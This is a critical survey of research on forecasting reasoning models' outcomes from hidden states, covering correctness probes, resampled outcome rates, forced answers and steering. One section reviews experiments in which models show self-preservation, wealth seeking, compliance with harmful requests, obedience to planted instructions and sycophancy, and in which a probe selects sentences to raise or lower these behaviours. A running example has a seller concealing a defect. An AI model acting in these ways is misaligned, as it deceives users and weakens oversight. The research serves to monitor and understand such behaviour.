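In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. The model wrote one greedy answer of at most 512 tokens to each problem. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the last layer's hidden states predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. David concludes that a model's internal assessment of its own success emerges within a few tokens.

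The experiment can't separate predicting how an attempt will end from recognising hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so someone who knew only which half a problem came from would predict correctness with 76.5% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe detects more than this difference, since its AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each half, and with only one answer per problem, we can't compare attempts at the same problem. David's baselines used the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length so far, but not the text of the question. Together they reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

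The probe's score fell later in the traces. David attributes this to easy problems finishing early, which changed the mix of traces that remained. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached 512 tokens, and those were mostly wrong answers to hard problems. The probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within each half. The token limit may also have affected the labels, if the scoring counted unfinished answers as wrong.

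Bulut tested almost the same probe on public data containing 256 sampled attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. At four tokens, the AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to David's figure. Bulut then compared attempts at the same problem, using the 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. In this comparison the probe had an AUROC of 0.496, and it did no better than chance at any of ten positions up to 512 tokens.

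The reconstruction's pooled AUROC had dropped to 0.59 by the 16th token, while David's stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens. The models and sampling rules also differ. Bulut's result shows that difficulty can produce a score like David's, but other factors may also have contributed to the original.

Bulut also found a little information about individual attempts. A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state reached at most 0.556, at 32 tokens. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, three of the 22 problems showed a clear signal at four tokens, and the model rarely failed any of the three. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

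### Forecasting before the first token

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, made their first forecast before the model had written anything. They tested two small models, neither specialised for reasoning, on three collections of maths problems. The models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Their probe was a small neural network applied to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. As a baseline, they trained BERT, a text classifier from 2018. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

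| Model and problems | BERT, prompt only | Probe, prompt only | Probe, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cn-k12 (school exams) | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

The probe beats BERT in every row, though some of the gaps are small relative to each figure's standard error of about 1.5 points. Afzal and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations that BERT can't get from the text. The gap could also mean that BERT is poor at estimating how hard a maths problem is.

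Before the first token, the hidden state is the same for every attempt at a question, so the probe can only pick up information about the question, and its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The forecast can help someone decide which questions to give the model, but not which attempt to stop.

The gain in accuracy from seeing the rest of the answer varies. For Llama-3.1-8B, seeing the full answer helps a lot on AQuA and hardly at all on the other two sets. The jump to 80.2% for Mistral-7B on AQuA may have occurred because its wrong answers often included a remark that the question or the listed options might contain a mistake. BERT's accuracy also rose, to 71.8%.

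Another weakness is that Afzal and colleagues took the intermediate measurements at 10%, 20% and so on of each answer's final length, which is unknown while the model is still writing. If the 10% mark falls at token 50, the full answer has about 500 tokens, so a probe that detects position can infer the final length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* shows that such a leak can matter. A published predictor of agent failure reached an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

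### Comparing attempts at the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* also provides the most direct test of whether hidden states can be used to predict how a particular attempt will end. Two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each tried to fix the same 500 real software bugs ten times. The researchers cut each attempt after the model's first, third, fifth or tenth turn and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at four layers. No task appeared in both training and test data. To score the probes within tasks, they used 142 tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen on which the model had both succeeded and failed.

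The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn, for Qwen, was reliably above chance, at 0.551. A feature that directly encoded the outcome scored 1.0, so the method could find a signal. The Laguna data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53.

The same hidden states identified the software project with an AUROC of up to 1.0 and encoded length almost exactly. In pooled scoring, a baseline using three simple length measures beat the best Laguna probe by 0.03 to 0.09 at every cut. Within tasks, that baseline scored about 0.50.

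The hidden states may not be missing anything, because V may have barely moved by the tenth turn. If half of the attempts at a task have V = 0.45 at the cut and the other half have V = 0.55, even a perfect estimator of V would have a within-task AUROC of only 0.55. Distinguishing a poor probe from an outcome that is still undecided requires restarting attempts from the same prefixes, which neither this test nor Bulut's reconstruction did.

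Evidence from the visible text of agents' runs partly supports the second explanation. On 63,657 runs of at least ten turns, a text-based predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Stronger models were also harder to predict. Across 17 models in another dataset, the score was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Results from small models may therefore overstate how well early forecasts would work on current ones.

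Question-level forecasts are still useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen solved 162 of the 500 tasks when a policy chose them by estimated success rate and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in order. Stopping bad attempts early would require much better forecasts. In simulations with Laguna, adding a monitor to do this helped only once its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

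### Testing a forecasting claim

The training and held-out data should at least be split by question, so that no question appears in both. When Subhnil and colleagues split their traces at random, 97.6% of the held-out traces shared a question with a training trace. Compared with splitting by question, the random split hardly changed the AUROC (0.817 instead of 0.814 for their smaller model), but it more than doubled a measured difference between two kinds of failure. Splitting by question doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because a probe can still learn what hard questions look like in general.

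Researchers can remove that effect by sampling several attempts at each question and comparing successes with failures on the same question. With only one attempt per question, they can still check whether hidden states improve on a predictor that uses only the question. Bulut ran this kind of test on two small models, with the analysis fixed in advance. The question-only predictor had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding fifteen measures of the model's internal activity over the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.17, which is too wide to tell whether the added measures improve prediction.

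Even when a probe can tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question, the information it uses may also be visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and compares pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question before the result appears in either. A probe applied to 48 tokens of each answer had an AUROC of 0.74 on 73 pairs, but a simple predictor based on word frequencies in those tokens did as well. On 237 pairs, the word-frequency predictor picked the correct answer 76% of the time, against 71% for the probe. In most pairs the result came later in the correct answer, so both predictors may have been detecting how close the model was to finishing. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares ten sampled answers per question. Its probe distinguished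 correct from incorrect answers to the same question well above chance, but so did a count of how many of the ten gave the same answer.

Hidden states depend only on the text, so a text baseline tests whether a predictor that uses less compute can extract the same information. The result depends on how good that predictor is. For Subhnil and colleagues' smaller model, the probe's AUROC was 0.814. A logistic regression on eleven text features, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.755, and a more flexible classifier on the same features reached 0.778. The better baseline reduced the probe's apparent advantage from 0.059 to 0.036, below the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require.

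AUROC measures only ranking, so it is not enough for evaluating forecasts meant as probabilities. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose scoring the forecast at every prefix with a strictly proper loss and summing the results with fixed weights. Only a forecast equal to V_t at every step gets the best expected score. In their experiments, recalibrating the forecasts sometimes changed this score substantially but barely changed AUROC. Scoring every prefix also exposes a probe that only recognises questions, because its squared error stays the same from the first sentence to the last, while the error of a probe that follows the trace should fall towards zero.

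Balancing the training data can spoil calibration. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 22% of the Olympiad problems, but Afzal and colleagues trained on a set of answers of which half were correct. On the original mix of problems, a forecast of 0.5 from a probe trained this way would correspond to a success rate of about 0.22. David trained a probe with equal total weight on correct and incorrect answers, which has the same effect. A researcher who knows the true success rate can correct the forecasts afterwards, but AUROC does not show whether a correction is needed.

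## Probes trained to reproduce resampled outcome probabilities

Researchers who have already resampled a set of traces can train a probe, called a rate-trained probe, on the measured rates. Its label for the seller's eighth sentence is 0.40, whereas a label-trained probe would get a 1 or a 0 because it learns from how each trace ended.

Both kinds of probe have the same ideal forecast. If K restarts from a prefix give a certain rate, the log loss against that rate equals the average log loss over K separate examples, one for each restart, labelled 1 or 0. Using rates only removes noise from the labels, which matters more in testing than in training. Fitting a probe to thousands of prefixes already averages out much of the noise, and extra restarts from one prefix don't add new prompts. In testing, rates let a researcher check whether a forecast of 0.73 was right at one particular prefix.

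Zur and colleagues made this comparison on algebra questions, and Kortukov and colleagues made it on behaviours such as refusal.

### Ten algebra questions

Zur and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, to think step by step through ten multiple-choice questions from AQuA. They applied Forking Paths Analysis to one response per question to get a distribution over final answers at every token. They then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the hidden state at the same token.

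The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If resampling gives answer k the probability o_k and the probe gives it q_k, the divergence is the sum of o_k log(o_k/q_k) over all the answers, which is zero for a perfect match. If there are only two answers and resampling gives the first a probability of 0.40, a forecast of 0.63 for that answer has a divergence of about 0.11, and a forecast of 0.70 has a divergence of about 0.19, using natural logarithms.

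On held-out tokens, the probe on Llama's eighth layer had an average loss of 0.11. Guessing that all answers were equally likely gave 1.53, and putting all the probability on the most common answer gave 0.85. The 0.85 is hard to interpret because the usual formula gives such a forecast an infinite loss whenever any other answer has a nonzero probability, so the figure must involve an adjustment that the paper doesn't describe.

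The probe clearly beats both guesses, but its errors could still be large. By Pinsker's inequality, a loss of 0.11 guarantees only that the forecast for any given answer is off by at most 0.23 on average.

### A second model reading the same text

Zur and colleagues also tested whether the probe used information beyond the meaning of the text. They fed the same responses to a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict Llama's outcome distribution. At layer 8, these probes had a loss of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for probes trained on Llama's own hidden states. The gap widened in later layers, where the loss rose for Gemma and stayed low for Llama.

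Llama's hidden states add no information to the prefix, but the outcome distribution also depends on Llama's weights, which generate the continuations. Llama's states may therefore reflect how Llama in particular tends to continue a text, which Gemma's states would not be expected to reflect. Zur and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of this.

The evidence for that interpretation is weak. Gemma is the smaller model and may be worse at algebra, and it was also processing text that another model wrote. A fairer test would use one or more control models at least as capable as Llama, and many more than ten questions.

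Zur and colleagues' data split is a bigger problem. They held out token positions rather than questions, so a test token may be right next to a training token from the same response. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, resampled up to 1,000 times at each token and found that outcome curves are smooth except for a few sudden changes. On a curve like that, someone could forecast well by copying the distribution from the nearest training token, without understanding the text. Comparing the probe with the two simple guesses doesn't rule this out.

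Gemma's probe had the same neighbouring tokens to learn from, so the control partly accounts for interpolation between them. Position alone might explain most of the drop from 0.85 to 0.19, but it would not obviously explain the further drop to 0.11. That gap could also arise if one model's states are easier to interpolate between than the other's. The experiment does not show how well the probe would do on a new question.

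Other work suggests that a probe's advantage over the visible text depends heavily on which text-based method it is compared with. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on hidden states forecast correctness 48 tokens into the reasoning with an AUROC of 0.758 across questions, compared with 0.515 for simple surface features of the text and 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier. A language model fine-tuned on the same text did better than these two simpler methods, and the paper concludes that hidden states don't beat every text-based method.

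By contrast, in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a copy of the target model to read one finished trace and forecast how often the target model would give the same answer if it ran again. The labels came from ten runs per prompt. The trained copy's forecasts were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same traces, but those two models had no training on the task, which could explain the gap. A forecaster that started from random weights also did worse than the trained copy. This shows that the target model's weights are a better starting point than random ones, but another trained model's weights might have worked just as well.

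### Steering before and after the answer settles

Zur and colleagues also tested how easily they could change Llama's answer at different points. To steer towards an answer, they collected 500 responses that ended in it and 500 that didn't, averaged the hidden states of each group at one token position, and subtracted one average from the other. They added this vector to the hidden states from a given token onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that gave the target answer, minus the probability of that answer without steering.

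In the main example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. At token 114, Llama wrote "loss", and its outcome distribution swung towards a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and almost never after it. Across the tokens of this example, the correlation between steering success and the target answer's probability was 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four examples was 0.64.

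Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. Their correlation doesn't quite measure this, because it uses the probability of the target answer, which is high at 0.95 even though the model is then nearly certain. In the book example, probability and uncertainty fall together, since the correct answer goes from possible to almost impossible. The subtraction used in scoring doesn't create the effect. It would favour steering late in the response, when the answer has become improbable and its probability has more room to rise, but steering failed there.

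The drop might occur because, once Llama has written the word "loss", an answer of 3% profit would contradict it. The steering vector in this example also came from token 200, near the end of the response, when the answer had probably already appeared, so it may encode having stated an answer more than heading towards one.

### Six behaviours in four reasoning models

Kortukov and colleagues ran much larger experiments, using four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six tests. Three are multiple-choice tests of whether a model prefers a quick reward, its own survival or personal wealth. The other three test whether it complies with a harmful request, follows an instruction planted in its input, or sides with a user who is in the wrong.

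For each prompt, they sampled ten traces, cut every trace after each sentence, and sampled new continuations from there. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in all six tests, most prompts had mixed outcomes, which leaves something to forecast during the reasoning. When all ten traces end the same way, the outcome is probably nearly settled from the start.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each sentence to predict the resampled rate. They used 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing, so this probe, unlike the ones in the algebra experiment, was tested on prompts it hadn't seen. The mean absolute error was around 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice tests and typically between 0.1 and 0.2 on the other three. Every probe beat a forecaster that always predicted the average rate. A non-linear probe usually did only slightly better than the linear one,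 which suggests that a more flexible classifier of the same hidden state wouldn't help much.

The probe's accuracy in identifying whether the behaviour was more likely than not ranged from 64% to 91%, and was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test.

These scores probably overstate how well the probe forecasts during reasoning, because the test prefixes include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible. Some behaviours are also rare or very common. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose wealth in only 7.7% of its normal responses, so always forecasting that it wouldn't would be right more than 90% of the time.

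The probe may also be recognising prompts, much as a correctness probe can recognise hard questions. A model will usually refuse a request for instructions to build a weapon but often comply with one for a rude joke. Kortukov and colleagues had the ten traces per prompt needed to compare traces within prompts, but they didn't report that comparison or test a text baseline.

### The noise in the test itself

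Resampled rates are estimates, so even a probe that output the exact outcome probability would appear to make errors. The table shows the mean absolute error that such a probe would get.

| True outcome probability | Measured against 10 continuations | Measured against 30 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.072 |
| 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| 0.98 | 0.033 | 0.022 |

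The values are the same for probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. They come from the binomial formula, which assumes that continuations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Forking Fast* confirms that this holds in practice. The disagreement between separate batches of continuations shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Bigelow and colleagues tested two models, one of which was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, resampled by sentence.

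Kortukov and colleagues give the number of continuations as ten in the body of their paper, but an appendix lists thirty for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and ten for the other models. This matters for their example of two opening sentences, beginning "Okay" and "Alright", which led to compliance 70% and 40% of the time. With ten continuations each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.21,

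so the gap of 0.30 is only 1.4 standard errors. If both openings really led to compliance 55% of the time, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. With thirty continuations the gap is 2.4 standard errors, and chance would produce one this large about 3% of the time. Even that is weak evidence for an example picked from a large dataset, in which many pairs of openings would differ by this much through luck. Small differences in wording may well change what a model does, but this pair doesn't establish it.

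Noise explains much less of the probes' error on the multiple-choice tests. Squared errors from independent sources add up, and the squares of average absolute errors roughly do too. With an observed error of 0.25 and a noise level of 0.11, the probe's own error is about √(0.25² − 0.11²) = 0.22, so its forecasts would still have large errors even with perfect labels.

On the other three tests, noise could be a larger share of the observed error. If the outcome probabilities were all near one half, even a perfect probe would have an observed error above 0.10 when scored against ten continuations. So where a probe reached 0.10 with ten continuations, many of the test prefixes must have had fairly settled outcomes, which are easier to forecast. If the observed error were 0.15 and the true probabilities were around 0.9, the probe's own error would be about 0.13.

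When resampling uses three restarts, its estimate is off by an average of 0.25 if the true probability is 0.5, and 0.21 if it is 0.7. These errors are about the same as those of the multiple-choice probes. At a true probability of 0.9, an estimate from four restarts is off by an average of 0.13, about the same as the probes on the other tests. So a forecast from one of these probes is roughly as precise as an estimate from three or four restarts, and it takes almost no compute once the probe has been trained.

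The noise also limits the accuracy a probe can reach. At a prefix with a true probability of 0.6, ten continuations produce a majority for the behaviour only 63% of the time (a five–five tie counts against it), so a perfect probe would be marked wrong more than a third of the time. How close 64% or 91% is to the best possible score depends on how many prefixes have a true probability near 0.5.

More continuations would fix this but would take more compute. *Forking Fast* offers a method that needs less compute, which pools the counts from neighbouring sentences but stops wherever the curve seems to jump. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this made 30 continuations per sentence about as informative as 93 without pooling. The benefit comes from the flat stretches of the curve. In tests on a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw counts around the largest jumps (0.20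 or more).

### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in hidden states. What they call a detection feature responds to behaviour already in the text. In the car sale, it would respond when the seller writes, "No, I haven't seen any oil." A prediction feature would reflect, while the seller is still reasoning about the options, how likely the seller is to write that later.

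Researchers usually build steering vectors by comparing finished responses that show a behaviour with responses that don't, as Zur and colleagues did. Kortukov and colleagues argue that this method finds features for detecting a behaviour. To test whether such features also work for forecasting, they trained a second linear probe using only hidden states from final answers and applied it to the reasoning. It forecast much worse than the probe trained on all sentences. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, and the probes performed about equally on the final answers.

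A probe trained only on finished lies seems a poor choice for forecasting deception during the reasoning. The stronger conclusion, that models represent past and future behaviour differently, is harder to justify. The second probe's training data included no hidden states from the middle of a trace, and probes often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Its training labels were also nearly all close to 0 or 1, since the outcome is usually clear by the final answer. It would therefore tend to make forecasts near 0 or 1, which lead to large absolute errors when the outcome is still open.

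One way to separate these explanations would be to use some reasoning sentences to adjust the second probe's outputs, while keeping its direction in the hidden state fixed. If the second probe then forecast nearly as well as the first, the two would be using much the same information.

Kortukov and colleagues also describe prediction features as capturing the model's intentions, but a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the same information to generate its text.

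### Choosing sentences with a probe

Their control method, Future Probe Controlled Generation, uses the forecasts without altering the activations. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence. The probe (here the non-linear version) scores the hidden state at the end of each, and the software keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest forecast, depending on the aim. This process repeats for each sentence until the response ends.

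The table gives the percentage of responses that showed each behaviour, for two of the four models.

| Behaviour | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: reduced / normal / increased | gpt-oss-20b: reduced / normal / increased |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a quick reward | 5.1 / 46.2 / 88.9 | 10.3 / 24.0 / 60.2 |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1 / 43.1 / 81.2 | 6.3 / 7.7 / 25.3 |
| Preferring survival | 22.6 / 47.0 / 78.1 | 34.7 / 51.8 / 63.3 |
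| Complying with harmful requests | 29.0 / 70.2 / 89.5 | 3.3 / 15.7 / 43.3 |
| Following planted instructions | 28.2 / 61.6 / 82.1 | 58.0 / 85.3 / 94.0 |
| Siding with a user in the wrong | 13.8 / 69.7 / 93.9 | 43.2 / 58.5 / 86.7 |

The rate moved in the intended direction in all 48 cases across the four models. A few of the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, such as the fall from 7.7% to 6.3%, which is based on about 300 responses.

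This is better evidence that the probe tracks the reasoning than the error scores are. All ten candidates continue the same prefix, so recognising the prompt would not help the probe choose between them. Picking one at random would be ordinary sampling and would not change the average rate, so the probe must be ranking the candidates better than chance.

The ranking doesn't have to be very good, however, because small gains add up. Suppose a trace has 30 sentences and starts with an outcome probability of 0.5. The expected squares of the changes add up to 0.25, so a typical sentence changes the probability by about 0.09. If the probe's scores correlated at only 0.1 with the true changes, keeping the best of ten candidates would gain about 0.014 per sentence. Over 30 sentences the gain would be roughly 0.4, or somewhat less in practice because the probability has less room to move as it nears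 0 or 1. A probe only slightly better than chance at comparing sentences could therefore produce shifts as large as those in the table.

How choosing sentences compares with ordinary steering depends on the model. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Kortukov and colleagues considered only steering strengths that spoiled fewer than 10% of responses. Compared with steering at those strengths, choosing sentences had a stronger effect on three behaviours, about the same effect on one and a slightly weaker effect on two. With gpt-oss-20b, steering was stronger on three tests but ruined almost every response on the other three, where choosing sentences still worked. With QwQ-32B, steering was usually stronger.

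On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, in nine of twelve cases. Choosing sentences raised it in only one, partly because the model itself wrote every sentence this method keeps. But 15% of responses didn't follow the required format when the researchers used the method to make R1-Distill-Llama-8B side with users more often, and 18% didn't when they used it to push gpt-oss-20b towards wealth.

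The main drawback is having to generate ten sentences for every one kept, though even two candidates had a clear effect in the experiments. The experiments didn't compare the probe with a text classifier choosing among the same candidates. If one candidate reads "I should refuse this" and another "I can help with this," a classifier that sees only the words could make the same choice as the probe.

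### The tendency, the exact value and the jumps

Rate-trained probes are best at predicting the general tendency of a trace. In most of the settings that Kortukov and colleagues tried, the probe correctly predicted whether a behaviour was more likely than not at well over two thirds of prefixes, on prompts outside its training data. An unknown part of this accuracy comes from recognising prompts and from sentences in which the behaviour had already appeared.

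The exact probability a probe predicts is much less reliable. An error equal to that of an estimate from three or four restarts is small enough for choosing which traces to examine more closely, but too large for telling 0.4 from 0.6 at a single prefix. Even this accuracy may not carry over to other tasks. Subhnil and colleagues tested a rate-trained probe on hard maths problems, and its average error was larger than that of forecasting zero at every step.

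No one appears to have directly replicated either comparison yet. The closest later work is on a different kind of model. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two small models that reason in six steps of hidden states without writing any text. They added random noise to the later steps to get different continuations. They then trained several kinds of probe, including a small transformer of their own, to forecast whether the final answer to a school maths problem would be correct.

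Across problems, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86, but among continuations of the same problem, their rank correlation with the resampled success rates was only about 0.1. Using the forecasts to choose between continuations didn't help. The best of 90 configurations scored 0.9 points below the model's normal accuracy of 42.3% (the interval for the difference was −4.7 to 2.9 points). At least one of 16 attempts was correct on 53.3% of the problems, so there were good continuations to choose. Wang and colleagues also tried training a probe specifically to rank continuations of the same problem, without success.

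Equally weak rankings could produce both this result and the large effects of choosing sentences, even though the two seem to conflict. A small advantage can accumulate over a response with dozens of sentences, but has little chance to do so in a model with six steps. The tasks also differ, since a sentence in favour of refusing a request is strong evidence of what the model will do next, while a mistake in a calculation may leave no obvious sign.

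Neither Zur and colleagues nor Kortukov and colleagues tested whether their probes can find jumps. A low average error does not show that they can, because a trace has room for only a few large jumps, and a probe could miss all of them with little effect on its average error. If a probe's errors of 0.13 to 0.22 were independent from one sentence to the next, the error in the difference between two neighbouring forecasts would be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.18 to 0.31, which would hide most jumps of 0.3. But a probe that is too high at one sentence is probably too high at the next as well, in which case the difference could be more accurate than either forecast.

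A direct test would compare changes in the forecast with changes in the resampled rate, using enough continuations to tell real jumps from noise. Kortukov and colleagues have released their rates for every sentence, so other researchers could start without resampling everything again.

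## The answer a model would give now and the answer it will reach

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. A researcher can also cut the reasoning off to see what the model would answer at that point. The researcher takes a prefix, usually adds the marker that closes the reasoning, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and lets the model complete it. The completion is the forced answer. In the car sale, the seller would have to disclose or conceal the leak right after the eighth sentence, without further reasoning.

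Let F_t be the probability that an answer forced at step t has the outcome. In the invented example, 40% of restarts from the eighth sentence ended in concealment, while the probe gave concealment a probability of 73%. If forcing the seller to choose at that point also produced concealment 73% of the time, the probe would estimate F_t well but forecast V_t poorly.

At the end of a trace the two probabilities agree, because a forced answer there is just the final answer. Zhou and colleagues use this to interpret the gap between them earlier in the trace. F ends up equal to Y, and the average of Y over all continuations from the prefix is V_t, so V_t − F_t is the average amount by which F will change during the rest of the reasoning. In the example this is 0.40 − 0.73 = −0.33, so further reasoning makes this seller less likely to conceal the leak.

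F can therefore drift predictably, unlike V. When F and V are the probabilities of a correct answer, F_t − V_t is also the accuracy gained by stopping now. Zhou and colleagues describe two traces that both have V = 0.5, with F = 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Stopping would raise accuracy in the first and lower it in the second, but even a perfect forecast of the final outcome would be the same for both.

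### An unfinished sum and a guess that doesn't last

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, asked Qwen3-32B for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. They cut the trace after its first tenth. All eight continuations from there reached −50, but the forced answer was 50, and it kept the wrong sign until about 80% of the way through the trace. They also gave the model f(x) = 2^x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. Again all eight continuations were right, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of f. In both cases the model could reliably solve the problem but had not yet solved it.

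Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced the opposite mismatch. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model would have given the right answer if stopped, and inserted a sentence announcing an earlier error and naming a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately afterwards, it was right 32.2% of the time and gave the named wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

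The model didn't write that sentence, and an answer forced right after it may just repeat the last number in the text. But confident guesses also appear and then disappear in ordinary traces. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) describes a question about printing part of a tuple (a kind of list) in Python 3. Partway through the reasoning, a probe trained to predict the model's final answer gave about 90% probability to an option that would have been right in Python 2. The model then identified the difference between the versions and switched answers. Without resampling from that point, we can't tell whether it would nearly always have switched, or whether this was the one trace in ten that a 90% forecast should get wrong.

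### Free continuations and forced answers from the same prefixes

Wang and Zhu measured both quantities at nine points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of its length. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models, which they ran with the reasoning mode on and off. At each point, they sampled eight free continuations to estimate V and used greedy decoding to force one immediate answer. The table shows the percentage correct at the 10% mark on MATH-500 (competition math problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

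| Model | MATH-500, free | MATH-500, forced | GPQA, free | GPQA, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 70 | 25 | 64 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 74 | 21 | 60 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 75 | 34 | 73 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 76 | 29 | 65 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 22 | 82 | 19 |

The largest gap is 70.4 points, for GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500. GPQA questions have four options, and several of the forced scores on GPQA are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

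Wang and Zhu conclude that models have the answer before they can state it, and that between 52% and 88% of the reasoning comes after the answer is recoverable. One of their own checks suggests a simpler explanation, that the answer was recoverable mainly because the model could solve the problem anyway. On the MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, continuations from the 10% mark were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch. Voting usually raises accuracy, so the comparison isn't exact, but the first tenth of the trace seems to have added little.

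Wang and Zhu's test with damaged prefixes also fits this explanation. Replacing 30% of the tokens in an early prefix with random ones lowered the success of continuations by only 2.8 points. A drop this small could mean that the model hardly needed the prefix, though they take it as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state.

A finer series of cuts on 50 problems shows the difference between V and F. As the cut moved from 2% to 50% of the trace, free continuations stayed around 90% correct, while forced answers rose from 32% to 91% correct. The outcome was fairly predictable throughout, and the reasoning raised the accuracy of forced answers to about the same level as free continuations.

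The wording used to force an answer also matters. Across five phrasings, the gap at the 10% mark ranged from 39 to 94 points, and asking GPT-OSS-120B for a bare number produced no correct answers. Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to this kind of disruption. They prove that it can't exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. This bound holds for any two distributions, so it would also hold if the wording did no harm and the model hadn't finished calculating.

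Wang and Zhu's free continuations succeeded less often late in the traces. For GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, the success rate fell from 91.0% at the halfway point to 79.3% at the 90% mark. Wang and Zhu take this as evidence that extra reasoning can disturb a good answer, but a length limit probably caused the drop. Since 96% of the model's full traces were correct and V has no average drift, continuations from the 90% mark should have succeeded about 96% of the time. Wang and Zhu mention capping continuations at twice the length of the remaining trace, which leaves little room near the end.

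### How often the forced answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tracks only the forced answer, recording it after every sentence. It finds that, for Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. After the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The paper describes much of this later text as explanation that follows the decision.

That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. When the model had to choose a tool, the forced answer almost never changed, and on about half of the multiple-choice questions it stayed the same throughout. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer flipped briefly about three times per trace, so the paper also smooths the series by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences. Arithmetic can be very different. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen2.5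 models after each step of a school maths problem. Their accuracy after the first step was less than 5% of their accuracy after the full reasoning, and it then rose gradually.

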